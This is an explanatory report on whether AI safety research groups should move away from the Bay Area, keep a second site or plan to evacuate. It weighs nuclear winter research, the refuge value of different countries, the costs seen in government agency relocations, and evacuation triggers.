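A feature that protects a place from one catastrophe can leave it more vulnerable to another. An island's isolation can keep out a disease, but if its power grid fails, the island is far from anyone who could send transformers or engineers. A large industrial base can produce emergency food when crops fail, but it usually relies on digital systems that a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse could disable. Engineers can often run an old grid by hand, as they did in Ukraine after Russian cyberattacks, but they may not be able to do the same with a modern one.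 Wind and solar power produce less when soot blocks the sun.

Anyone who wants a single score therefore has to decide how much each danger matters. Jehn and colleagues say the available evidence is not enough to determine whether being an island is worth more than having a capable state, and that some of these choices are value judgements. An AI safety group has an easier problem than a national government because it can consider only the catastrophe it is worried about.

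The review still places Australia first. It is the only country described in the literature as resilient to all three kinds of catastrophe, though Japan and New Zealand also qualify if the reviewers' own inferences count. This is only partly independent support for the island study, because Boyd co-wrote the review and the review counted how often documents mentioned each country. The reviewers note that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and that other countries may look worse only because nobody has studied them. Uruguay, a stable democracy with plenty of food and hydropower, is a likely example.

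Differences within a country can matter as much as differences between countries. Cities depend on daily deliveries of food and other goods, so a group that moved from Berkeley to central Sydney would still run short of them if deliveries stopped.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

The strongest reason to move to the Southern Hemisphere is the risk of nuclear winter. That would happen only if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, which is above the rain clouds, so rain can't wash the soot out.

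Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after six possible nuclear wars, producing 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. World calorie production falls by 7% in the mildest case and by about 90% in the worst, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*.

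Crop losses after a nuclear war would vary widely by country. Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even "limited" nuclear war would starve billions* lists the losses of major food crops in the second year after a war. After a war that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, Canada loses 96%, the United States 67% and Australia 7%. After a war between the United States and Russia, Canada and the United States each lose over 99%, and Australia loses 24%. If these figures are even roughly right, neither Canada nor rural America would be a refuge from the famine.

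The number of deaths depends on what people do as well as on the climate. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would adapt only in limited ways. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) describes other models in which countries keep trading and quickly change what they produce, for instance by relocating crops and farming seaweed. Those models suggest that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. But nobody knows how governments would keep food trade going after a nuclear war, and a research group would be unwise to rely on that trade.

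Sceptics mostly question the earlier steps of the nuclear winter theory. A severe winter requires an attacker to hit many cities rather than mainly military bases. The cities must contain enough flammable material, and the separate fires must merge into firestorms instead of dying out under rubble. The fires must produce a lot of black soot, most of which must reach the stratosphere before rain removes it and then stay there for years. One participant in an online discussion doubted so many of these steps that he put the chance of no temperature change at over 90%. He also wanted alignment researchers moved or evacuated, and thought stocked sites inside the United States would be good enough.

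Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make the theory look less likely than it is. If five independent steps each have a 70% chance, the chance of all five is only 17%. But these steps are not independent, since a city that burns intensely is also more likely to send soot high into the atmosphere. A step can also happen in part. If only a third of the predicted soot reached the stratosphere, there would still be a famine, though a smaller one.

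Two groups of scientists disagree most about the fires. Researchers around Alan Robock at Rutgers University expect firestorms to lift large amounts of soot. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, find firestorms very unlikely even where there is a lot to burn. Jehn notes that many of the alarming studies come from a few researchers and reuse the same climate data, while Los Alamos has not made its data and code easily available. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that a nuclear winter would undermine, because a country that attacked first would starve along with its victims. That is a reason to want independent checks of the laboratory's work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

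The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the latest major assessment, did not choose between them. It reviewed the research at the request of the US Congress but ran no models of its own. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and is especially large for the fires, their smoke and how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide to fires in modern cities, which use different materials. The committee also criticised some earlier studies for assuming that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

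According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether that much would get there. The *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, also reported severe cooling in the scenarios with the most soot. A United Nations study due in 2027, described in UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, may clarify the matter but will face the same shortage of data on burning cities.

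### How much the dispute changes the choice

*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined one paper from each side and allowed for attacks aimed mainly at military targets. It estimated that 20% of large nuclear wars would cool the land by at least 1°C, and that only 1% would cool it by at least 4°C. One reply objected that the model in effect assumes firestorms are unlikely, which is the point in dispute. The 1% is therefore better read as a sceptical estimate than as a compromise between the two sides.

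The benefit of moving to Australia depends heavily on how likely a nuclear war is to cause a severe winter. Suppose that the chance of a large nuclear war involving the United States is 0.1% a year, and that a severe winter would kill half the people in a small American town but nobody in Australia. If 1% of such wars caused a severe winter, living in Australia instead of the town would reduce each person's risk of death by 5 micromorts a year. If half of them did, the reduction would be 250 micromorts. Hardly anyone would emigrate to avoid 5 micromorts a year, which is less than half the nuclear risk that forecasters thought San Francisco's residents faced in a single month of 2022, but 250 is large enough to take seriously.

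If the sceptics are right, a small American town in a well-chosen place would give a researcher most of the available protection from dying in a nuclear war, but it would do less to protect the research. Even without any cooling, a large war could destroy much of the American power grid, ports and industry, leaving researchers without data centres or salaries. Australia would probably still have a working government and some industry, at least for a while. So a group that wants to keep doing experiments has a reason to move there even if there is no nuclear winter, provided Australia can cope with the loss of trade.

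### Four destinations for a Bay Area group

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that the group chooses a site away from obvious targets and moves before anything happens.

| Hazard | Nearby smaller city | Remote part of the US | Canada | New Zealand or Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area earthquake | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Single bomb on San Francisco | Good, if clear of fallout | Good | Good | Good |
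| Large nuclear war, little cooling | Fair | Good for survival, poor for research | Fair | Good, if some trade continues |
| Severe nuclear winter | Poor | Poor | Poor | Best available, especially Australia |
| Severe pandemic | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good, if the border closes in time |
| Serious disorder in the US | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |

Moving to a smaller city nearby, such as Chico or Reno, solves the most common problem, a Bay Area earthquake, and staff could still drive to Berkeley. But Chico is less than 100 kilometres from an air force base, and Reno is usually downwind of the Bay Area and Sacramento. A widespread failure of power or food deliveries in the Bay Area would probably also affect both cities because they are so close.

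A remote part of the United States offers better odds in a nuclear war if the group avoids the missile fields of Montana, North Dakota and the area where Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado meet, and the land downwind of them. Parts of southern Oregon would qualify. But in a severe nuclear winter, the group would face failed harvests and perhaps no running water. Jehn and colleagues cite research suggesting that frost reaching deeper into the ground could damage most drinking water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes nearly all of the mainland United States.

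Canada would protect the group from American unrest or a hostile American government. It offers much less protection from nuclear war, because it belongs to NATO and most Canadians live close to the American border. Vancouver, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from a US nuclear submarine base. Canada's crops also do as badly as any in the nuclear winter models. The country's health system would help in a pandemic, but its long land border would be hard to close completely.

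Australia is a better choice than New Zealand for most research groups because it has more food, energy and industry. New Zealand makes sense for a group that worries mainly about pandemics or Australia's military ties. Boyd, replying to a reader of the island study, recommended preparing at least two islands in different hemispheres, partly because an electromagnetic pulse aimed at Australia might also affect New Zealand.

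### Visas, computing and colleagues

American citizens can move freely within the United States, but staff on H-1B visas usually cannot start work in another metropolitan area until their employer has filed new paperwork. Canada has long admitted American citizens in many scientific and technical occupations under the North American trade agreement without first checking whether a Canadian could do the job, but this doesn't help the many Bay Area researchers from other countries. Australia and New Zealand offer work visas for skilled staff, but these generally require an approved employer, so a foreign organisation would need to set up a local branch or find a host such as a university.

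Rich donors have an easier route to New Zealand. Bullough reports that the government has cut the cost of its investor visa, dropped the English requirement and reduced the time an investor must spend in the country from three years to 21 days. Australia has closed its investor visa, but neither country's change makes much difference to researchers on a salary.

The timing of a move matters more than the type of visa. In March 2020, New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. A group that planned to fly there once a pandemic began could easily be kept out by the policy that made the country safe.

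In ordinary times, internet connections would be adequate in all four places, except at some rural American sites. Researchers in Sydney or Auckland can rent processors in Oregon, because a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter for an experiment that runs overnight. But Boyd and Wilson counted only four undersea fibre connections between New Zealand and the rest of the internet, and found that some of the country's major banks kept important data abroad. Microsoft and Amazon have since opened data centres around Auckland. Sydney, Melbourne, Toronto and Montreal have much larger ones, but a data centre is useful in an emergency only if its local operators can run it without the American parent company. Any group that plans to rely on one should ask about this before moving.

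Canada has the strongest AI safety community of the three foreign countries. Toronto and Montreal have leading university groups, and the Canadian government opened an AI safety institute in 2024. Montreal also has LawZero, a safety research non-profit that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Australia has a smaller community, including the Gradient Institute in Sydney, and its government announced its own AI safety institute in late 2025. New Zealand has only a handful of people in the field. Within the United States, Pittsburgh has Carnegie Mellon, which produced more AI safety articles than any other university in the count, but the rural places that would be safest in a war have almost no AI safety researchers.

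## What does it cost to move a research group?

The greatest harm from moving is usually the loss of people who decide not to go. In three government relocations out of Washington and London, between half and nine-tenths of the affected staff left instead of moving. Two of the agencies were producing as much as before within about two years, but the move was still harming another a decade later. No AI safety organisation has published the cost of a move made for safety, and MIRI called off its search before moving anyone. The best available evidence therefore comes from these government bodies and from studies of inventors and scientists.

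### Three government relocations

The US Department of Agriculture moved most of two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in September 2019. The Economic Research Service employs mainly economists who study food and farming, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards about $2 billion a year in grants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes what happened to them in *Agency Relocations* (2022). GAO also examined the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after about a tenth of the country's land, in *Bureau of Land Management* (2021). The bureau had moved its headquarters to Grand Junction, a small city in Colorado, and other head office jobs to states across the West.

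From 2005, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved most of its London work to Newport in south Wales, where it already had a site. Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, assessed the results in a 2016 review of economic statistics for the government.

| Relocation | Staff who moved | Effect on the work | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture research agencies to Kansas City | Under half | Research output halved at one, grants slower at the other | About two years, but much less experienced staff |
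| Bureau of Land Management to Grand Junction and other western offices | 41 of 176 (23%) | Delays to guidance and policy | Vacancies still 17% above their starting level after 22 months |
| ONS to Newport | 101 of just over 1,000 (10%) | Weaker analysis and poorer statistics | Incomplete after ten years |

The agriculture economists had to drop some work to keep up with the rest. Their journal articles and research reports fell by half between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, according to Government Executive (2023). But they published as many market outlook reports as before, because the law requires those and managers gave them priority. An AI safety group has few such legal duties, and nearly all its work is the sort the economists cut.

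At the grants agency, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 to 235 days. Another set of grants went out about two months late after seven of the agency's eight budget staff left. The agencies had also lost managers, which slowed hiring because too few people remained to choose new staff.

By September 2021 both agencies had largely recovered their numbers and output, but their staff were much less experienced. Before the move, more than 80% of the staff at each agency had worked there for over two years. Two years after it, 66% of staff at the economists' agency and 79% at the grants agency had been there for two years or less. GAO counted reports but did not judge their quality, so its count doesn't show whether the newcomers' work was as good.

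Remote work also helped the agencies recover, because they no longer required all staff to live in Kansas City, where the government had moved them. By late 2021 only about two-thirds of the Economic Research Service's staff were based there, and over the following months the grants agency hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs.

The evidence on output is weaker for the Bureau of Land Management. The bureau had 121 vacant headquarters posts when it announced its move and 326 eight months later. Most of the 13 managers GAO interviewed blamed the vacancies for delays in writing or clarifying policy. One said an office had been making decisions from outdated guidance. The bureau borrowed people from its state offices to fill the gaps, which left those offices short of staff. Hiring restrictions dating from 2017 made all this worse, so the move does not explain the whole problem. In September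 2021, about a year after the bureau finished moving, the government announced that the headquarters would return to Washington.

The ONS lost more of its staff than either American body and took longest to recover. Compiling national accounts, the statistics behind figures such as GDP, is a specialised skill learned mostly on the job, and few of the people who had it moved to Newport. Bean judged that the loss of expertise had done "significant – though not necessarily permanent" harm to the office's capability and the quality of its statistics.

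The harm also spread to teams that had enough staff at first. In 2005 ONS had set up a centre to measure public service output, and it was among the best in the world. When the national accounts work moved, many of the centre's experts left to fill vacancies in that team. ONS had also changed its priorities, and it stopped developing the centre's methods, which in 2016 were still largely those of 2008. In a small AI safety group, the researchers with the most original projects could likewise end up setting them aside to keep their colleagues' projects going.

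### Would a voluntary move lose fewer people?

A research group would probably do better if it chose the place together and gave people a year to prepare. The three governments imposed these moves and handled them badly. Agriculture officials told GAO that the department's leaders had instructed managers not to collect employees' views. Agriculture staff had about four months to decide whether to move after learning which city it would be, and land management staff had 30 days to answer a letter. Union officials thought that a site nearer Washington, such as Raleigh in North Carolina, would have kept some of the agriculture staff, because they could have gone home at weekends.

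AI safety researchers may also find it easier to move than staff at the Economic Research Service did, because they are generally younger. Before the move, 81% of the Service's staff were 40 or older, and people of that age are more likely to have children at school and a partner with an established career.

Safety researchers, on the other hand, have very good alternatives to moving. A government economist who stayed in Washington could look for work at another federal agency, but a safety researcher who stays in Berkeley can apply to several neighbouring organisations or to an AI company that pays far more. Moving a short distance doesn't guarantee that staff will stay either. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) lost the largest share of its staff when it moved from London to Newport, only about two hours away by train, although the move took several years, which gave them plenty of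 time to find other jobs in London.

Managers can get a rough forecast of how many staff would leave by asking them. The agriculture department's briefing papers, based partly on conversations with employees, predicted that 65% to 75% of the economists would leave if their agency left the Washington area. The prediction was reasonably accurate. But when the department claimed that the move would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years, as another GAO report records, it ignored this prediction and assumed that nobody would leave.

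People may also agree to move and then change their minds. In January 2020 the Bureau of Land Management told GAO that 90 of the 179 staff who had to relocate had accepted. The later count was 41 of 176. GAO does not explain the drop, and different ways of counting may account for some of it, but a manager would be unwise to assume that everyone who accepts early will move.

A research group would probably lose between a fifth and a half of its staff in a well-run voluntary move. This is a guess, and the true figure would depend heavily on the destination.

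### Does working away from a hub lower output?

Even a group that kept everyone might produce less in a place with few other researchers. The best-known evidence is *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors and compared the number of patents each produced with the number of inventors in the same field and city. The ten largest clusters held 69% of inventors in computer science and 77% of those in semiconductors.

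Moretti found that inventors in larger clusters produced more patents, with an elasticity of 0.0676. This means that a cluster 10% larger goes with about 0.65% more patents per inventor. For an inventor who moves from a cluster of size *A* to one of size *B*, the formula predicts that output will change by a factor of

*(B / A)^0.0676*

Moving to a cluster half the size would lower output by about 5%, to one a tenth of the size by about 14%, and to one a hundredth of the size by about 27%. In the 2019 version of the paper, Moretti also calculated that spreading every field's inventors evenly among American cities would cut the country's patents by about 11%.

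These estimates assume that large clusters make inventors more productive. But productive inventors may choose large clusters, or something else, such as a local subsidy, may both attract inventors and raise their output. Moretti used two tests to rule out these explanations. One checked whether inventors' output changed when they moved to another city. The other used growth in the same field in other cities to isolate changes in cluster size unrelated to local conditions.

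Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors*, reports that both tests contain serious errors. The first did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving. In the second, the code did not sort the data by city, so it calculated changes between different cities instead of changes over time within one. After Wiebe corrected these errors, neither test showed a significant effect. The journal that published Moretti's paper has accepted the criticism for publication.

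This does not prove that clusters are useless. Wiebe notes that the data may record some moves wrongly, which would hide a real effect. In a separate post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, he lists eight smaller problems, and correcting them does not always weaken the case for clusters. The link between cluster size and patents is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti reported. But patent quality, measured by citations, falls as clusters grow. Wiebe advises readers not to change their minds much because of this paper.

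He began the work because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety, had hired him to extend Moretti's study. The funder was using the study to decide its grants on housing policy.

Moretti's other evidence comes from Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline after 1996 cut the local high-tech cluster by about half. Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) gives his estimate that Rochester inventors at other companies became 20% to 32% less productive than they would otherwise have been. That is several times the 5% drop the elasticity predicts, so having fewer inventors nearby was probably not the only cause. These companies may have lost an important customer, for example, or the inventors' best colleagues may have left town. None of Wiebe's ten criticisms is specifically about the Rochester estimate, but the estimate comes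 from a single city with one dominant employer.

Researchers have also studied whether people work less well together when they are far apart. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu measured the distance between team members for about 20 million papers and four million patents from the past half-century. They counted a paper as disruptive if later researchers tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. Teams spread over more than 600 kilometres were roughly a fifth less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one city. Members of the dispersed teams tended to share out technical tasks and were less likely to help conceive the idea or design the research.

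The teams were not randomly assigned, and people may choose distant partners for projects that are already less original. Citations are also a crude measure of originality, and most of the data comes from before video calls were common. The result is only partly relevant to a group that moves together, because its members would still share an office. It matters more for a group that lets half its staff stay behind and work remotely. Letting them stay would reduce departures, but the split team might have fewer new ideas.

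Leaving a hub probably reduces a researcher's output by between 0 and about 15%. However, patents are a poor measure of alignment research. The effect could be larger in a young field where much of the knowledge is not yet in papers, but nobody has measured it.

### What would be different for an AI safety group?

An AI safety group would find it harder to replace staff than the agriculture department did, because the department could recruit from all the economists in the country. If the AI safety field has one or two thousand people, a group of 50 that lost half its staff would need to recruit between 1% and 3% of the field, or train newcomers from neighbouring subjects, which would take up the time of its remaining experienced staff.

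Twenty years after the move began, *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (Devereux, 2025) found that ONS still struggled to recruit and keep skilled staff, because most of its offices are outside major cities and other departments pay analysts more. The review attributed ONS's recent failures mainly to its leaders' decisions about priorities and money, so location is at most part of the explanation. But a group that moved somewhere cheap and cut salaries to match could face the same two obstacles to recruitment.

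Partners' careers would limit where a group could move, as commenters warned MIRI. Agriculture officials also said that spouses' jobs helped decide whether employees moved. A partner who is a doctor or teacher could find work in most towns, though some would need a new licence. One who works for a technology company would need a large city or an employer that allows remote work.

*Moving Out* (2020), a report by the British think tank Institute for Government, proposes tests for whether a civil service relocation is likely to succeed. One is whether the local labour market has the skills the office needs. Another is whether enough jobs move, including senior ones, to make the new office self-sustaining. For an AI safety group, Pittsburgh or Toronto would pass the first test, but hardly any remote town would. The second is easier to pass, since a small group can move its leaders too.

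Distance from governments and companies would matter most to policy researchers and to groups that test companies' models. One manager at the Bureau of Land Management complained that Grand Junction had no direct flights to Washington, and others worried about coordination with the rest of the government. ONS had a similar difficulty with the officials and economists who use its figures. Civil Service World's *Office for National Statistics will have increased London presence "within a year"* reports that ONS had cut its London staff to about 50, then decided around a decade after the move to expand there again. A group that moved to New Zealand might soon be paying for a small office in San Francisco or Washington.

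A theorist needs officials much less, but may depend on conversations with a few people who work on the same problem. If those people are at Constellation in Berkeley, a weekly video call could partly replace those conversations, but not the chance meetings, which are hard to value because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

Many groups rent their computing, which would add little to the cost of moving because the price is the same wherever they log in. A group that owns machines would have to ship or sell them. A group with special access to a company's unreleased models would need to check that the company will let it use them from another country.

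### What could a group gain?

Cheaper housing is the most obvious benefit. In a town like Bellingham, MIRI's staff could have had more space on the same salary, or the same space on a lower one. British employers that had left London by 2004 reported saving 20% to 30% a year, and one of them also cut its annual staff turnover from 23% to 4%. Employers with bad experiences may have been less keen to report them, but moving can help an employer keep staff, even though it can also lead some to leave. Researchers in a smaller city would meet fewer recruiters from AI companies.

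The staff at the new location may also be happier. On a standard survey of American government employees, the Economic Research Service's score for engagement and satisfaction fell from 67 in 2018 to 37 in 2019, then rose to 79 in 2021. The grants agency's score fell from 45 to 20 and then rose to 70 over the same years. Much of the rise must come from new staff who had chosen the job replacing unhappy ones, and some may come from working at home.

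MIRI's hope that its researchers would think better at a quiet site is plausible for theorists, some of whom find the Bay Area's social life and constant AI news distracting. Other researchers find that social life stimulating, and there is no good evidence on how much more the theorists would get done elsewhere.

A move abroad could also widen the pool of candidates. Many able researchers cannot get permission to work in the United States, where H-1B visas for skilled workers are limited in number and most private employers must enter a lottery for them. In September 2025 the American government added a $100,000 fee for many new applicants outside the country. A Canadian or Australian office could employ some of the people this excludes. Others could move to the United States but don't want to, and most respondents to the *EA Survey 2024* lived outside the major hubs. When the grants agency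 stopped requiring some recruits to live in Kansas City, its officials thought the change brought in more candidates.

Over a long period, a group might even start a new hub. Bean thought Newport could become a centre for statistics and advised against moving the work back to London, because ONS would then lose the staff it had trained in Wales. Likewise, an AI safety group that regretted its move after five years and returned to Berkeley would lose the staff it had trained in its new location, and would bear most of the cost of moving again.

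### One-time and continuing costs

The figures below illustrate the cost of moving a hypothetical group of 50 people with a budget of $10 million a year. In this example, 20 people leave instead of moving, and output immediately falls by 40%, then recovers steadily over two years. The other amounts are round guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time** | | |
| Moving expenses | 30 people at $30,000 | $0.9 million |
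| Recruiting replacements | 20 people at $50,000 | $1.0 million |
| Search, legal fees and double rent | | $0.5 million |
| Lost work | 0.4 of a year's output | $4.0 million |
| **Continuing, per year** | | |
| Visits to hubs | Four trips each at $1,500 | $0.3 million |
| Distance from other researchers | 0% to 14% of output | $0 to $1.4 million |
| Cheaper offices and salaries | 10% of the budget | Saves $1.0 million |

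The one-time cost is $6.4 million, of which more than 60% is lost work. It would be about $4.2 million if only ten people left and $7.5 million if 25 did. The lost work is easy to overlook because the group would not pay salaries for empty posts, so its accounts might show a surplus.

The group's continuing costs could rise or fall. If distance from other researchers makes no difference, the group saves $0.7 million a year. If Moretti's original estimate is right and the new place has a tenth as many researchers, the group loses $0.7 million a year. Whether the move saves money also depends on salaries, since a group that has to match Bay Area pay to attract people would save only on rent. A foreign office would add the expense of a second set of accounts, taxes and employment contracts.

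Buying property would cost much more upfront. A campus of the kind MIRI wanted could cost several million dollars before any building work. The group could recover that money by selling the site later, but large rural properties with few possible buyers can take years to sell. Renting an ordinary office would let a group find out whether its staff liked the place before committing to it.

Researchers may worry more about losing time than money. In this example the group loses about five months of work, spread over two years in which it is never at full strength. For somebody who expects dangerous AI systems within those two years, that is about a fifth of the work the group could still do.

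## Is it better to move for good, keep a second site, or leave when danger rises?

For most research groups, a plan to leave San Francisco or London when danger rises probably gives more protection for its cost than a permanent move, but only if staff leave in time and don't leave too often for wars that never happen. A second site protects the organisation more than it protects its people. An archive is cheap enough that a group can make one without first estimating the danger. Havens probably cost more than any other response, and nobody in the field seems to have announced building one.

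### A worked example

This example is illustrative, and most of its numbers are round guesses. Twenty researchers in San Francisco are thinking of moving to a place with no risk from nuclear war. If they stay, each faces 14 micromorts a month, the middle of the range that forecasters gave for the city in March 2022, and the risk stays at that level for five years. The expected number of deaths is

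*20 people × 60 months × 0.000014 = 0.0168*

If each researcher has 30 working years left, moving saves about 0.5 research-years.

A permanent move also takes a lot of time away from research. Suppose five of a group's 20 staff refuse to go and each takes a year to replace, which loses five research-years. The other 15 lose two months each to house-hunting, packing and settling in, which adds 2.5. The total loss is 7.5 research-years, about 15 times what the move saves.

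However, the group loses those years now, while the years it saves would come after a nuclear war. So the move is worthwhile if a year of research after the war is worth at least 15 times as much as an ordinary year.

The estimate of 14 micromorts already includes the assumption that three-quarters of well-informed residents would leave before an attack. If nobody in the group would leave beforehand, the risk is four times as high, and moving saves about two research-years. To justify moving, research after the war would then have to be worth only about four times as much as ordinary research.

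The result also depends on how many staff refuse to move. Judging loosely from government relocations, an organisation might lose between a fifth and a half of them in a well-run voluntary move.

| Staff who leave | Research-years lost | Value needed if most would evacuate | Value needed if nobody would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 3.3 | 7 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 of 20 | 6.7 | 13 times | 3.3 times |
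| 5 of 20 | 7.5 | 15 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 of 20 | 11.7 | 23 times | 5.8 times |

Nobody knows how much more valuable research would be after a catastrophe. It might be worth more because fewer researchers would be left, perhaps with more time before anyone built dangerous AI. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant guessed that their own work might be ten times as valuable after a nuclear war, because a shaken world would be easier to influence. They then settled on three to five times as closer to what they believed. That is far below 15, but about what a group with no evacuation plan would need. If an experimental researcher had lost access to computers, their work could easily be worth less than before.

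The example makes moving look better than it is in several ways. It counts every survivor as a working researcher, though many would be growing food or looking after relatives. If they managed only a quarter of their usual research, the 15 would become 60. The new place would also have some risk, and if that were a fifth of San Francisco's, the 15 would become 19. The five who refused to move would still be in danger. The figure of 14 micromorts a month is for a crisis, so it is probably too high for a five-year average.

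Other omissions from the example favour moving. People who leave the group might join another AI safety organisation nearby, and the field would then lose little of their work. The example also counts only deaths, but some survivors of an attack on San Francisco would be too badly hurt to do research again. Scoblic put the risk in London at about 15 times the forecasters' figure. If San Francisco's risk were also 15 times as high, the move would save about as many research-years as it lost.

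### Leaving when danger rises

An evacuation plan would lose much less work under the same assumptions. If the group goes away for a month at a time and gets half its usual work done while away, it loses about 0.8 research-years per evacuation. It could evacuate nine times before losing as much work as it would by moving permanently.

If three-quarters of the staff would get out before an attack, the plan saves about 1.5 research-years over the five years. Two false alarms would lose about 1.7 research-years. To make up for that loss, research after a war would have to be worth only 1.1 times as much as ordinary research, compared with 3.7 times for a permanent move by a group that had no plan.

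This depends heavily on people leaving in time. Scoblic thought that 70% of informed Londoners would still be in the city when a weapon hit it. If the same were true of San Francisco, the plan would save only 0.6 research-years, and the required value would rise to 2.8 times. A third false alarm in five years would then make the permanent move better value.

The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *Overreacting to current events can be very costly* (2022) that people were likely to leave too readily. She expected many effective altruists to flee big cities if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, spend weeks watching the news in places with poor internet, and give up more than the danger justified. She thought they had also overreacted to Covid-19, and knew of a healthy young person who had died after avoiding medical care for fear of the virus.

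She started with Samotsvety's October 2022 forecast, from which she took an expected loss of 3 to 100 hours of life for someone who stayed in London. The forecasters gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. If London is in danger only after such an attack, the expected loss once it has happened is the earlier figure divided by 0.16, or roughly 20 to 600 hours.

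A commenter got a much higher number, about 1,700 hours, by running the forecasters' model with Russian use set to certain. Piper found that one method of combining the forecasts gave less than 100 hours and another about 1,000. She suspected that people who flee usually lose a number of hours between those two figures, so whether to go could depend on the averaging method.

All these figures compare leaving at once with never leaving. Piper pointed out that the realistic alternative to leaving at once is to leave at the next bad sign. Leaving at once therefore helps only if war comes without another sign, or if so many people are fleeing by then that nobody can get out. This is a strong argument against leaving at the first sign, but it assumes that there will be a second sign.

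She said she would leave San Francisco if American officials believed Russia was preparing to strike first, if the United States used a nuclear weapon, if Russia used one on a city such as Kyiv, or if Russia declared war on NATO. American intelligence had known details of the invasion plan in advance, and she expected it to warn of nuclear escalation too. She accepted that the use of a battlefield nuclear weapon could also be a reasonable trigger, depending on where people would go and how well they could work there. She would take it as a particularly bad sign if such an attack surprised American officials, because they might not foresee the next step either.

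One commenter planned to leave San Francisco for a few weeks after any nuclear use in Ukraine. They roughly estimated that each hour they stayed in the city after that would shorten their expected life by about two hours, and they put the chance of a very fast escalation at no less than 1% to 5%. Another reader worried about traffic, since somebody stuck in a car on the way out of San Francisco is worse off than somebody in a basement there. Renting a house early would secure somewhere to go but would not reduce the risk of getting stuck on the way. A third expected most of the danger to fall in the two weeks or so after the first weapon was used, and suggested coming home if nothing more had happened by then.

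### Where to go

Piper recommended going to another populous city nearby instead of somewhere remote. For people in San Francisco, she thought Santa Rosa, about 80 kilometres to the north, was nearly as good as the middle of the mountains. Eugene in Oregon was another possibility, and both cities have good internet and other people to work with. She saw no reason for Americans to leave home unless they lived in Washington, New York or San Francisco, or near a base that launches nuclear weapons.

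This is good advice for an alert that ends peacefully, as most probably would. Staff could drive to Santa Rosa in an afternoon and lose little work. But if a bomb destroyed San Francisco, Santa Rosa would be full of refugees and probably without power, and research there would be hard for a long time. Eugene is about 700 kilometres away, so the group would be better off there after an attack.

An older evacuation guide on LessWrong recommends New Zealand, partly because it admits many tourists easily. The guide says people who could afford to leave during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have been right to do so, even though no war followed. It also says flights would probably have seats available, because few people fled in 1962. But that is a single case from a time when foreign travel was much rarer, and a group of 20 with families needs a lot of seats.

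New Zealand has since become a more practical place to stay during a long alert. Visitors can now work remotely for foreign employers for up to nine months, and citizens of about 60 countries need only a cheap electronic permit to enter. A group could make sure that every staff member has a permit and passport ready. Some staff still couldn't leave at short notice, such as those with sick parents, shared custody of children, or an American visa that makes it risky to leave the country.

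### False alarms and war without warning

In June 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum advised readers to decide in advance which events would make them leave, so that they could act quickly. Its examples were the use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and a disease that spread as easily as Covid-19 but killed more people. It presented relocation as mostly a personal decision, though it could also help others if the person's work would be valuable after a catastrophe. If nothing happened, people could go home and might remember the trip as something like a working holiday.

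The post relies on Sentinel, a small organisation that looks for early signs of global catastrophes, to provide warning. Sentinel has a list of possible triggers and would send an emergency message to its newsletter subscribers if something particularly alarming happened. Nuño Sempere, one of the 2022 forecasters, helps to run it. Sentinel's *Emergency response team*, a page for volunteers, cites Samotsvety's success in foreseeing the invasion of Ukraine about two weeks before it began. Two weeks would be plenty for a group that had already rented a house, but one success doesn't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

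Sentinel has had less money for acting on a warning than for issuing one. Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, reported that they had given emergency response a lower priority that year for lack of funds. They wanted $130,000 to build an alert system that would send messages by phone, text and email, and to run it for a year. They also wanted $45,000 for three practice exercises. Sentinel has also called its emergency response team "somewhat inactive". The newsletter still goes out every week, so an emergency message may well arrive, but an AI safety group that relies on it should also have one of its own staff watch the news.

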